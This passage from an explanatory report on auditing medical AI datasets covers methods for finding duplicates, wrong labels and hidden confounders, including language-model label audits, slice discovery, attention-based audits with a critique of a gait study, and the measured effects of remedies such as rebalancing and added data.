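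Recording a patient code for every image is a better solution, because developers can then split the data by patient. The oral health prototype's team could have used the file names of its microscope images in a similar way, to split them by original image. A platform had made several altered copies of each training image, and the file names showed which original each copy came from. The team instead pooled all the images and split them again at random, and 96 of the 109 validation images came from the same original as an image in the training set.

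### Finding wrong labels with confident learning

Confident learning is a common way to look for wrong labels. It flags records whose label a model confidently rejects:

1. Use cross-validation to get, for each record, the probability of every label from a model that didn't train on that record.
2. For each label, take all the records that have it and average the probability the models gave to that label. This average is the label's threshold.
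3. Flag a record if the probability of a different label reaches that other label's threshold.
4. Sort the flagged records so that people can check the least plausible labels first.

Suppose the model's average confidence is 70% for "malignant" and 90% for "benign". The software flags a lesion labelled benign if the model gives it an 80% chance of being malignant, but not if the chance is 60%. Each diagnosis has its own threshold because a model may usually be more confident about one than the other.

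SelfClean looks for wrong labels without training a model on the labels. For each image, it finds the distance s to the nearest image with the same label and the distance d to the nearest image with a different label, then calculates d² ÷ (s² + d²). A low score suggests the label may be wrong. If a lesion labelled benign is 0.4 from the nearest benign image and 0.1 from the nearest malignant one, its score is 0.01 ÷ 0.17, or 0.06. If the distances were reversed, the score would be 0.94.

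Both methods did badly in the most thorough test on medical images. For *CleanPatrick* (2025), Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues had 933 medically trained crowd workers check Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 skin photographs covering 114 diagnoses, with labels taken from the captions of online dermatology atlases. Experts reviewed a sample of the results. Based on the workers' answers, 4% of the images didn't belong in the collection, 21% were near-duplicates and 32% had wrong labels.

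Confident learning had an AUC of 0.48 at finding the wrong labels, which is no better than chance. SelfClean's AUC was 0.58. Its average precision was 39%, compared with the 32% expected from reading the images in random order, so its list would save an auditor very little work.

The test may underrate the software. Workers agreed with one another less about wrong labels than about the other two faults, so some of the errors in the answer key are debatable. They were also asked whether a label was clearly wrong, so the software might find subtler errors that they let pass. But telling apart 114 skin diseases is a realistic task, and real auditors will face similar disagreements.

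### When the model learns the error

The main objection to confident learning is that the model learns from the labels it is supposed to check. This does little harm if the errors are random. If somebody mislabels one in ten pneumonia X-rays at random, the model can still learn what pneumonia looks like from the other nine, and its predictions will contradict many of the wrong labels. Systematic errors are harder to catch because the model learns to repeat them. The Mount Sinai labels counted possible pneumonia as pneumonia, so a model trained on those X-rays would do the same, and its predictions would match the wrong labels.

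The best measurement of this effect comes from RVL-CDIP, although it contains business documents rather than medical data. Seven volunteer undergraduates spent about two years checking the labels of all 400,000 pages, and a project leader reviewed every label they doubted. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. In the test set of 40,000 pages, 4,719 labels (11.8%) were wrong or uncertain.

Larson and Leach then ran confident learning with 11 models trained on the original labels. Depending on the model, the method found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong or uncertain labels. It estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the test labels were wrong, at most about half the real figure. It found the fewest errors with the model that had the highest test accuracy, probably because that model had learned the collection's mistakes best. Among pages labelled "letter", 31% of the test labels were wrong, and the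 method found an eighth of these errors. Most of the "letter" pages that the reviewers relabelled were memos, and the models had learned to classify such memos as letters.

Between 40% and 57% of the flagged pages had a wrong label, three to five times the rate in a random sample. So confident learning can save time when an auditor wants to correct some errors, but a short list of flagged records isn't evidence that the other records are labeled correctly.

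A simpler rule, flagging every page where the model's top choice differed from the label, found more errors. It caught 24% to 38% of the mislabeled pages with about the same share of false alarms, but gave reviewers more pages to read.

### Language models as auditors

Language models can read a doctor's notes and compare them with the label, which avoids training a model on the suspect labels. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, used them to audit MedCalc-Bench. This is a set of patient descriptions with questions that ask for a medical score, such as a patient's risk of bleeding. Its creators had used an older language model, GPT-4, to pull the facts from each description, and simple programs to calculate the score. The audit of the 1,047 test questions had three phases:

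1. A newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked each label with the help of web search. It did so five times for each question, and the researchers counted a label as a likely error if at least four runs rejected it. This flagged 279 labels, or 26.6%.
2. The same model calculated each score again without seeing the original label, also five times. It gave a sufficiently consistent answer for 887 questions. For 220 of these, the answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and for another 66 the model concluded that the question couldn't be answered. Together they make up 27.3% of the test set.
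3. Three doctors calculated the answers to 50 of the most disputed questions, one doctor per question. In most cases they saw neither label.

The doctors agreed with the new label on 37 of the 50 questions (74%) and with the original on 10 (20%). Some errors in the original labels were obvious. In one, GPT-4 seems to have confused albumin with haemoglobin and recorded a value no living patient could have. In another, the program that calculated a coma score counted one item twice.

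These percentages apply only to the hardest disputes, so they don't measure the overall accuracy of either set of labels. The new labels were wrong in 13 of the 50 cases if the doctors were correct, and replacing labels automatically would have added those errors to the dataset.

Voting also protects against only some mistakes. If each run were wrong 10% of the time independently of the others, at least four of the five would be wrong in only about 1 in 2,000 cases. But if the model misunderstands a scoring rule, all five runs will probably make the same mistake, a limit Ye and colleagues acknowledge. The nearly identical error rates in the first two phases are also less reassuring because both phases used the same model.

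The wrong labels made newer models look worse than they were. Four leading models scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower in accuracy when graded against the original labels instead of the new ones. The labels also affected training. The team trained two copies of a small language model, rewarding one for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones. On the 50 questions that doctors had answered, the copy trained on the new labels was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% for the copy trained on the original labels.

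In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to check the labels of CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans. The model read 24,434 radiology reports and classified each of 18 abnormalities as present or absent, which gave 439,812 labels. These matched the dataset's own labels 96.4% of the time, leaving about 16,000 disagreements. Nearly a third of the disagreements concerned enlarged lymph nodes. Some of those reports appeared to mention only small nodes, which the original labels had counted as enlarged.

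Radiologists then settled a sample of the disputes, agreeing with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 about lymph nodes and 72 of 97 about other abnormalities. If the second sample is typical, accepting all of GPT-5.4's changes to labels for those other abnormalities would correct about 7,800 labels and make about 2,700 wrong. A vote among three language models did slightly better than GPT-5.4 alone on 100 randomly chosen reports.

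The radiologists compared the labels with the written reports, not with the scans. If the radiologist who wrote a report had missed a tumour, the report, the original label and GPT-5.4's label would all be wrong in the same way. The researchers also told the models to count a suspected abnormality as present, so developers who need only confirmed cases can't rely on the cleaned labels.

### How many faults do language-model judges miss?

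In MeditronFO, one clinician audited 60 questions and answers from an early version of the collection and rejected 10. Two language models then judged whether the same 60 were correct, with no report to check them against.

| Fault | Flagged by the clinician | Also flagged by Gemini 3.6 Flash | Also flagged by Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Unsafe recommendation | 4 | 2 | 2 |
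| Ambiguous question | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Hallucination (invented content) | 4 | 1 | 1 |

In every category, the models caught at most half of the faults the clinician found. The counts are very small, and finding 3 of 6 factual errors is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 88%. The clinician may also have been wrong about some of the errors.

The judges also scored each item on five criteria, and a coarser test that flagged every item with a negative score on any of them worked better. With Gemini as the judge, it caught 9 of the 10 rejected items but also flagged 17 of the 50 that the clinician had accepted. With Gemma, it caught 8 and flagged 11 of the accepted items. Using Gemini's list, a clinician could have read 26 items instead of 60 and missed only one of the bad ones. The models were more useful for choosing which items a clinician should read than for identifying what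 was wrong with them.

The two judges also disagreed. When they screened 200 of the patient cases that a language model had written for the final collection, Gemini flagged 24% and Gemma 9%. An auditor's impression of the data would therefore depend heavily on which judge they used.

Language models seem to find problems better when they can compare one document with another. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, had five models audit 50 bioinformatics tasks designed to test AI systems. Each task has instructions, a reference solution and a program that marks the answers. The models looked for contradictions between these parts. In another set of tasks, for example, the instructions named one data file and the solution used a different one. Together, the five models found 20 of the 24 problems that experts had identified, for less than $15. They also raised other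 possible problems that experts would have to check, so the result doesn't show how many warnings were false.

### Dividing the work between people and software

Software is clearly better than people at searching for copies. The oral health dataset has 10.5 million pairs of test and training images, and a person who spent one second on each would need about 73 working weeks, even without rotating any images. People are better at judging the pairs the software finds. In the skin photographs, workers agreed closely about which pairs were near-duplicates, while the software had trouble when one picture was a close-up of part of another.

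People have to decide what the labels mean. Nobody had published definitions of RVL-CDIP's 16 categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own and kept revising them as the reviewers found new cases. Scanned cheques appeared under both "budget" and "invoice", and someone had to choose between them. In chest CT, someone similarly has to decide how large a lymph node must be to count as enlarged. Software can show that a label is inconsistent, as GPT-5.4 did in CT-RATE, but radiologists have to set the rule for applying it.

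Few hospitals could spend two years on a full review, and most don't need to. Larson and Leach had earlier estimated RVL-CDIP's error rate from a sample of 16,000 pages, 4% of the collection. Their estimate was less than one percentage point below the rate the full review found in the training set. A sample is enough to estimate the error rate, although correcting every wrong label takes a full review.

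Auditors should also sample the records that the software didn't flag. The most accurate of the 11 models flagged 2.2% of RVL-CDIP's test pages, but 10.8% of the pages it didn't flag had wrong or uncertain labels. A random sample of 300 unflagged pages would have included about 32 of these, and reading the sample would have taken two and a half hours at 30 seconds a page.

In medicine, the people who check that sample may need more than the record itself. A radiologist can correct a label that misrepresents a report by rereading the report, but may need the scan, a biopsy or the patient's later history to tell that the report was wrong.

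## Can a trained model reveal a confounder that nobody recorded?

If the two-scanner hospital deleted the scanner names, G-AUDIT could no longer flag the scanner. But a model trained on the images could still use the difference in brightness, so an auditor can look for the confounder in how the model behaves. The auditor can test which parts of a record the model relies on, search for groups of patients on whom it fails, or make it rely more or less on a suspected shortcut and see how its errors change. These methods can point to an unrecorded confounder, but someone still has to check the suspicion against records or new data.

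### Replacing parts of a scan

Sybil is a model that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from a single CT scan. Part of it is an attention mechanism, which gives every part of the scan a weight and lets heavily weighted parts count for more. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Sybil*, used these weights only to choose which parts to test:

1. Mark the areas with the highest attention weights as separate regions.
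2. Remove each region and let a generative model, trained on lung scans, fill the gap with what would normally be there.
3. Run Sybil on every combination of original and replaced regions.
4. Calculate from the scores how much each region adds to the predicted risk, alone and together with others.

Suppose Sybil's score is 4 with regions A and B both intact, 3 with only A, 2 with only B, and 1 with neither. Region A adds 2 points whether or not B is intact, and B adds 1 point. If the two together added more or less than 3, the method would count the difference as an interaction.

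In one patient without cancer, half of the risk Sybil predicted came from two ECG electrodes stuck to the chest. In another patient, the most influential region looked like the metal snaps of a hospital gown. Neither was a recorded attribute, and the researchers had not told the software to look for them. Replacing randomly chosen areas of the lungs hardly changed the score, so Sybil doesn't react to just any edit. Two radiologists did about as well as guessing at telling generated tissue from real tissue, although they judged samples of lung and not the areas where electrodes had been replaced.

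This is good evidence that the electrodes raised that patient's score. Sobieski and colleagues also suggest that Sybil links electrodes with serious illness, which would be a confounder in its training data. They didn't count electrodes in the training scans, so the model could also be reacting to any unusual dense object. Comparing how often electrodes appear in the scans of people who did and didn't develop cancer could settle this.

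Some of a model's faults don't come from the data. Sobieski and colleagues also pasted nodules into scans and found that malignant ones added less to Sybil's score when they were near the edge of the lung. They suspect this happens because the network pads the borders of an image with zeros, which no change to the dataset would fix.

The method needs a region to replace, so it suits objects such as electrodes. It would work less well in the two-scanner hospital, where the brightness covers the whole image.

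### Searching for groups of errors

Another way to start is from the model's mistakes. If a model fails on many images that resemble one another, the images may share a feature that explains the errors. Slice discovery is the use of software to find such groups. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, applied it to medical images as follows:

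1. Compute each image's representation with a general-purpose network.
2. Add the audited model's prediction for that image.
3. Use a clustering program to sort the images into 15 groups, so that images in a group look alike and have similar predictions.
4. Compute the model's accuracy in each group, using test images with known labels.

They first tested this by adding bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to chest X-rays, making both more common in patients with enlarged hearts. An auditor who knew only about the lines would compare accuracy between images with and without them. That comparison missed the much larger gaps that the tags caused. The clustering exposed those gaps without information about either artifact.

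On unaltered chest X-rays, the model was about 90% accurate for most groups but less than 60% accurate for some. Grouping patients by the 20 recorded attributes revealed no group with accuracy that low. On skin images, the software found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions in which the model was right only 5% of the time.

Sorting images partly by the model's predictions can produce a low-accuracy group like the one in the skin result even without a hidden confounder. Suppose 20 of 10,000 lesions are malignant, and a model is right for 85% of malignant and 85% of benign lesions, regardless of their appearance. It will flag 17 malignant lesions and 1,497 benign ones. If the clustering program puts all the flagged lesions together, the accuracy in that group will be about 1% because the disease is rare. The experiment with planted tags is therefore stronger evidence for the method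 than the low scores on real images.

The choice of inputs to the clustering also matters. Bissoto and colleagues left out the true labels so that hospitals could sort new, unlabelled patients. In the two-scanner hospital, their version might sort the images by brightness and find 80% accuracy in both groups, which would not reveal the confounder. A version that includes the labels could separate the 100 healthy patients on scanner A and the 100 diseased patients on scanner B, all of whom the scanner rule misclassifies. An auditor comparing these two groups might notice that one had brighter images.

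Somebody still has to work out what the images in a group have in common. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) tried to automate this in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* by adding radiology reports and the technical data stored with each image. Their software compares the words attached to misclassified images with those attached to correctly classified images of the same diagnosis, and lists the words more typical of the errors.

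Researchers trained chest X-ray models with three planted faults and measured what share of the ten most typical images in the suspicious group had the fault. The baseline is the share among all misclassified images, without grouping.

| Planted fault | Baseline | Images alone | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes and other devices linked to the absence of a pneumothorax | 0.472 | 0.567 | 0.638 (images and technical data) |
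| Very few side views of enlarged hearts | 0.301 | 0.621 | 0.909 (technical data alone) |
| Wrong labels on some frontal views | 0.672 | 0.667 | 0.744 (reports and technical data) |

For the first fault, the listed words included "tube" and "line", which would lead a radiologist to the cause. This works without a column listing the tubes, but a radiologist must have mentioned them in a report. The very high score for side views is less impressive because the technical data include the view, so a table of errors by view would have shown the same problem. Wrong labels were the hardest fault to find, and only three of the seven combinations beat the baseline. The experiment included only models that were at least 10 percentage points less accurate on images with the planted attribute, so it doesn't show how often the software would wrongly flag a sound model.

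*Interpretable and Automated Bias Detection for AI in Healthcare* (Alexiev, 2024), a master's thesis, describes a framework from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that searches for sources of bias in any dataset or model without relying on human assumptions about what the bias might be. The framework uncovered serious biases in three clinical datasets and one biomedical dataset, in tasks that included predicting diabetes and the toxicity of molecules.

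In data used by a leading lung cancer risk model, the framework traced biases to patients' body mass index and the type of CT scanner. These biases lowered the AUC by around 10%, which would reduce an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.81. The scanner result resembles the invented example of the two-scanner hospital, and the search that found it was not aimed at scanners. But hospitals can record body mass index and scanner type. Without those records, an auditor would know only that a group of patients had poor results, not what those patients had in common.

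### Changing how much a model uses a suspected shortcut

Once an auditor suspects an attribute, the next question is whether the model's errors depend on it. A model may carry information about a patient's age without using it for the diagnosis. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, separate the two by training many versions of a model that differ in how much they encode the attribute:

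1. Train a network with two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for the suspected attribute, such as age.
2. Vary how the age output affects training. A positive setting pushes the network to encode more information about age, and a negative setting pushes it to remove that information.
3. Test how well a new layer can predict age from each finished network, as in SPLIT. The smaller the error in years, the more the network encodes age.
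4. Measure how much each network's rates of correct and false alarms change with the patient's age. A larger change means a less fair model.
5. Check across all the networks whether those that encode more age information are also less fair.

Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks on ChestXray14 to detect fluid around the lungs, five at each of 25 settings. The rank correlation between age information and unfairness was 0.22, a weak but statistically significant sign of a shortcut. They then removed patients from the training data until those with and without fluid differed in age by 11 years on average, and the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages, the correlation was no longer distinguishable from zero. The test therefore responded as it should when the researchers strengthened or removed the confounder.

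The same experiment showed that reading an attribute from a network isn't enough to tell how much the network's performance varies with that attribute. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, those trained on the balanced data had a 1.6% difference in performance per decade of life, compared with 47% for those trained on the skewed data.

The test also showed that a model for detecting enlarged hearts used race as a shortcut, with a correlation of 0.47. Some alternative versions of the model were fairer and just as accurate. For a model that recognises acne, the researchers concluded that age was not a shortcut, even though patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average and the model worked much less well for older people. But the acne correlation was 0.18 (p = 0.07), close to the 0.22 (p = 0.02) that counted as a shortcut for lung fluid, so the acne result is better read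 as uncertain.

Shortcut testing can't discover an unrecorded confounder, because its first step requires the attribute's value for every training patient. It is useful for checking a suspicion raised by another method, if somebody can supply the missing values.

### The gait study

Sadeghsalehi makes the boldest claim for this kind of audit, calling a gait model an automated data auditor because its attention weights led to a suspected confounder in a public dataset. The dataset contains 1,356 recorded walks by 260 people, who wore motion sensors on the head, lower back and both feet.

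For each sensor, a small network turns the recording into 128 numbers. Another layer gives each sensor a score and converts the four scores into weights:

weight of a sensor = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all four sensors

The weights always add up to 100%, so a sensor can gain weight only if others lose it. The exponential also exaggerates differences, so a sensor that scores 5 points below another gets less than 1% of the other's weight. The model multiplies each sensor's 128 numbers by its weight, adds the four results and predicts from the total.

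Sadeghsalehi trained one model for each of four tasks and averaged the weights over the test set.

| Task | Test patients in each group | AUC | Head | Lower back | Left foot | Right foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease or healthy | 4 and 11 | 0.821 | 32.9% | 3.4% | 11.2% | 52.5% |
| Hip osteoarthritis or healthy | 2 and 12 | 0.990 | 6.3% | 22.7% | 0.1% | 71.0% |
| Stroke or healthy | 8 and 11 | 0.950 | 22.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 77.4% |
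| Parkinson's disease or stroke | 4 and 7 | 0.657 | 51.5% | 0.2% | 46.8% | 1.5% |

A stroke or a worn hip often affects one leg more than the other, so a doctor would compare the two. The models for these conditions almost ignored the left foot, which led Sadeghsalehi to check the dataset's published description. Its laterality figures were 47 right to 2 left for stroke and 15 to 0 for the hip group. Sadeghsalehi concluded that nearly all the patients were affected on the right, and that the models had learned to look for an abnormal right foot.

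If that is correct, the models would probably miss patients with a bad left leg. But the evidence in the preprint fits other explanations at least as well.

The stroke figures are not surprising if they describe handedness, as their "ambidextrous" category suggests. About 90% of people are right-handed, so a random group of 49 has about a 12% chance of including at least 47 right-handers. If the figures instead recorded the side of the stroke, and strokes affected both sides equally often, the chance of at least 47 right-sided cases would be about two in a trillion, so the dataset's makers would have had to choose patients by side. The hip figures have no "ambidextrous" category, but the same reasoning applies. A random group of 15 people would all be right-handed about 21% of the time, while 15 hips would all be right hips about once in 33,000 times.

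The other two models also count against the explanation. If nearly every stroke patient had an abnormal right leg, the right foot should help to separate stroke from Parkinson's disease, yet the model for that task gave it only 1.5% of the weight. Sadeghsalehi suggests that the model had learned to ignore the right foot because it was a confounder. But training only reduces errors on the training data, and using a confounder that predicts the diagnosis reduces them. A better defence would be that Parkinson's disease also affects the right foot, so the sensor readings look abnormal in both groups. The model also performed poorly, with an AUC of 0.657 on 11 people, so its weights are weak evidence for either side. The model for Parkinson's disease also gave the right foot over half of its attention, although Sadeghsalehi reports no surplus of right-sided patients in that group.

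The test sets are very small. The 71.0% figure is an average over two hip patients and 12 healthy people, so it mostly reflects the model's behavior on healthy walkers.

Sadeghsalehi gives it a 95% interval of 65.7% to 76.0%, which is almost certainly too narrow. The interval comes from resampling the test samples, which seem to be walks rather than people. In the Parkinson's task, for example, the model correctly classified 94.5% of the healthy samples as healthy, which is possible with 55 walks (52 of 55) but not with 11 people (10 of 11 is 90.9%). Walks by the same person resemble one another, so counting them as independent overstates the precision.

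Some of the preprint's totals don't add up either. The four groups sum to 307 people in a dataset of 260, and the stroke group has 47 members but 49 entries for laterality. The sensors came from two manufacturers, and the preprint doesn't break the groups down by manufacturer. If patients were more likely than healthy people to wear one make, the make could reveal the diagnosis in the same way as the two scanners. A table of diagnosis by manufacturer would be a sensible first check.

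### Do attention weights explain a model?

Even with correct figures and a large test set, the study would depend on attention weights reliably showing what a model uses. Researchers have argued about whether they do since 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied language models, in which attention gives a weight to each word, and found that the weights often did not match other measures of importance. They could also replace a model's weights with very different ones and barely change its predictions.

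Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the second test was unfair. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights after training without changing the rest of the model, which computes them, so a real model might never produce their alternative weights. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) quotes Wiegreffe and Pinter's position that attention is "an explanation, not the explanation". On this view, a model's weights can give one valid account of its prediction even if different weights would lead to the same answer.

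A single model that ignores the left foot is a weak basis for an audit, because it shows only that this model could do without the left foot. An auditor wants to know whether the left foot carries useful information in the dataset.

Medical evidence from the last two years is mixed. In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) trained 1,000 versions of the same model on clinical records to predict deaths and the severity of illness, changing only the random starting point. The attention weights for the same patient differed considerably between versions, and the researchers judge them unreliable for clinical decisions.

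Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. They removed the inputs that each method marked as important, or as unimportant, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. The best method combined attention with gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an internal value changes slightly. It beat each of the other methods in at least four of the six comparisons. The study did not test attention weights alone, which the gait study used. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) summarises an earlier experiment by Serrano and Smith, which found that combining attention weights with gradients predicted the importance of words better than the weights alone.

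Sadeghsalehi accepts that attention weights can be unstable for a single patient, but argues that averaging over the whole test set removes the noise. Averaging removes noise that varies between patients, but every patient's weights come from the same trained model. If training happened to make the model give more weight to the right foot, it would do so for every patient, and the extra weight would remain in the average.

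As a hypothetical example, suppose a sensor's weight has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between patients and another 20 between training runs. Averaging over 100 patients in one trained model still leaves an uncertainty of √(20² + 20²/100), or about 20.1 points. Averaging over 25 training runs as well would reduce it to about 4. The gait study has one run per task, so its intervals leave out variation between runs, the larger source of uncertainty in this example. Yadav and Subbian compared weights for individual patients, not group averages, so the gait study's averages could still be stable, but nobody has tested this.

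Instability is especially likely between the two feet because their data describe much the same walk. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of closely correlated inputs can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order at the same time. For two interchangeable inputs, retraining reverses the order half the time. Their work mainly concerns SHAP, a different measure of importance, and the two feet are not perfectly interchangeable. But if each of the four gait models had favoured a foot at random, at least three would have favoured the same foot about 63% of the time, and three did. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 25 retrained models, after which interchangeable inputs come out about equal.

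Even if attention weights were stable across training runs, they would not prove that a model's answer depends on the inputs they highlight. *Learning What Matters* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models track a value that is overwritten several times, and only the last version counts. The attention was fairly consistent across five training runs, but in every example it included at least one outdated version that the answer did not depend on.

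*CVTA* (2026), which describes a model that forecasts measurements in intensive care, interprets an odd weight more cautiously. Most of the model's strongest attention links made medical sense, but one joined a blood-clotting time to albumin, a blood protein. The researchers wrote that such links may reflect limited data or unobserved confounding, and they did not choose between the two explanations.

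### Confirming a suspicion

The odd weights in the gait study were useful even if the author's explanation of them is wrong, because they led to a check of who was in the dataset. Reading the dataset's published description first would have done the same.

Several checks could settle the matter. The people who collected the data could report which leg each patient's illness affected, and whether the published figures describe legs or hands. Anyone with the data could retrain each model 25 times and see whether it still weights the right foot more heavily. They could also train models using only the left foot sensor. If these did just as well, the original models' near-zero weight on the left foot would mean only that one foot was enough.

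If nobody kept a record of which leg was affected, researchers would need new patients to test Sadeghsalehi's explanation. If it is right, the stroke model will detect people with a weak right leg and miss those with a weak left leg. Recording a few dozen of each would check this and show how much the suspected confounder matters to patients.

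## Does acting on a data audit make medical AI safer?

Some remedies for confirmed faults in a dataset make a model work better at other hospitals, but others have made models worse. Researchers have measured these effects almost entirely on test data, so there is little evidence about how the remedies affect patients.

### The options and their costs

Dropping a duplicate or correcting a wrong label is simple once someone has found it. A confounder is harder to remove because every record may be correct. In the two-scanner hospital, 400 of the 500 diseased patients were on scanner A and 400 of the 500 healthy patients were on scanner B. The table shows what the hospital's staff could do.

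| Remedy | In the two-scanner hospital | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drop records | Keep 100 scans for each combination of scanner and diagnosis | Loses 600 of the 1,000 scans |
| Collect more | Scan 300 more healthy patients on A and 300 more diseased patients on B | Time and money |
| Rebalance | Give the rare combinations more weight in training | The model depends heavily on 200 scans |
| Train the model to ignore the scanner | Penalise the model for carrying information about the scanner | May also remove real signs of disease |
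| Narrow the intended use | Restrict the model to certain patients | No help here, because the model can't recognise the disease on either scanner |

Rebalancing reduces the effective sample size. If scanner and diagnosis were unrelated, each of the four combinations would make up 25% of the scans. The common combinations make up 40% each, so their scans get a weight of 0.25 ÷ 0.40 = 0.625. The rare ones make up 10% each, so their scans get a weight of 2.5. After this reweighting, the scanner no longer predicts the diagnosis, but 200 of the 1,000 scans carry half of the total weight. The effective sample size, calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, falls to 640.

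Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several ways to make a model ignore a confounder. One group of methods splits the network's internal numbers into two parts, one for predicting the diagnosis and the other for predicting the confounder. Training then minimises

prediction errors on both tasks + λ × statistical dependence between the two parts,

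where the developer chooses λ. A higher λ separates the two parts more strictly, possibly at the expense of accuracy. All these methods need the confounder's value for every training record, so they can't remove a shortcut that nobody recorded.

If every diseased patient had been on scanner A and every healthy one on B, developers couldn't rebalance the data, because it would include no diseased patients on B or healthy ones on A. They could instead try knowledge distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a "teacher" model trained on cleaner data. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a test of this with planted shortcuts that matched the label in every training image. The new method had the best overall AUC on both datasets. In the same experiments, a model trained only on clean images did significantly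 worse on images that contained the artifacts. A hospital that deletes every X-ray with a marker from its training set may therefore get a model that does worse on X-rays with markers in the clinic.

### What happened to models after a repair

Testing a repaired model only on data from the hospitals it was trained on, as is usual, can lead a developer to reject an improvement. In an experiment by Zech and colleagues on pneumonia X-rays, balancing the pneumonia rates of the two hospital systems in the training data lowered the model's internal score, measured at those two systems, by 0.16, but raised its AUC at a third system by about 0.09.

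Müller and Berens found that their methods helped most clearly when the confounder was strongly linked to the label in training. The best models combined rebalancing with separation of the two parts, and did better than rebalancing alone with about the same amount of computation. They tested the methods on handwritten digits, chest X-rays with the patient's sex as the confounder, and eye scans with an artificial confounder. They knew the confounder in each case, but an auditor of a new dataset usually doesn't.

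Adding data can do harm if it introduces a new confounder. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, using breast X-rays from the screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada. Only 149 of the 5,997 exams were suspicious, so they added abnormal cases from a collection of digitised film and a Chinese digital collection.

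| Training data | AUC on Newfoundland test images | Suspicious images detected |
|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland only | 0.737 | 66% |
| With Chinese cases | 0.644 | 55% |
| With film cases | 0.640 | 55% |
| With both | 0.620 | 53% |

The models correctly cleared almost the same share of normal images as before, so the added cancers brought no benefit to offset the missed ones. An auditor could have objected before training, because every outside image was abnormal and its source therefore revealed its label. A separate model could also identify an image's source almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998). Neither outside collection has any normal exams, so the obvious fix of adding some from the same sources was not possible.

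The researchers think the models learned to recognise the source instead of the disease. If so, the models should have scored very well on mixed sets in which all the outside images were abnormal, but their AUCs were only 0.648 to 0.653. The test set also contained only about 30 suspicious exams, and the team trained only the last layer of the network, so a fully trained model might behave differently.

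Adding patients from a neglected group to the training data can also fail to improve a model's results for that group. Alloula and colleagues trained a chest X-ray model on data in which under 20% of patients had support devices such as tubes. Raising that share later did not improve the model's results for these patients. The researchers cite earlier studies in which performance on women's images stayed the same or fell as the share of women rose.

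A repair can even make a model look fairer by making it worse for some patients. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases in one group and 70% in another, and a developer adjusts it until it detects 70% in both. This closes the gap, but the model now misses 20 more of every 100 diseased patients in the first group and detects no more in the second. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down", and *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) reports that many popular fairness methods cause it. Developers should report each group's results before and after a repair, not only the gap.

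### A workflow with set remedies

In *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* (JMIR AI, August 2026), Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An tried to turn the sequence from audit to repair into a fixed procedure, with a planned response for each of four kinds of bias.

| Kind of bias | Trigger | Response | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | A racial group's share differs from its share of the target population | Weight each patient by the target share divided by the observed share, with a cap on large weights | Yes |
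| Integrity | At least 25% of a record is missing, or the patient has more earlier visits than 99% of patients | Tell the model which values are missing, and send flagged records to the model trained this way | Yes |
| Proxy | A column reveals a sensitive attribute such as race | Remove the part of the column that reveals it | No, because the final thresholds were unavailable |
| Temporal | The data change over time | Correct for the change | No, because the main dataset has no year or hospital |

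The study compared an ordinary model with one that used the weights and the information about missing values. The models predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The main dataset, Diabetes 130-US Hospitals, has 101,766 hospital stays. The study repeated the comparison on 63,996 stays from a synthetic set of US Medicare claims. It also tried some of the checks on 71,058 records from a national health survey, without building a model.

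| Measure | Diabetes, before | Diabetes, after | Claims, before | Claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.648 | 0.640 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| F1, averaged over both outcomes | 0.514 | 0.546 | 0.575 | 0.583 |
| Brier score (error in predicted risk, lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.187 | 0.183 |
| Largest gap between racial groups in the share flagged | 0.206 | 0.124 | 0.693 | 0.730 |
| Lowest group's sensitivity divided by the highest group's | 0.444 | 0.291 | 0.656 | 0.625 |

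The remedies did not improve the AUC on either dataset. They narrowed the gap between groups in the share of patients flagged in the diabetes data but widened it in the claims data. Sensitivity became less equal in both datasets, although the intervals are wide enough that this could be due to chance.

The better Brier scores are still poor. Predicting the average risk of 11.16% for every diabetes patient would give a Brier score of 0.099, less than half that of either model (lower is better). This is probably because both models gave extra weight to readmitted patients in training, which inflates the predicted risks.

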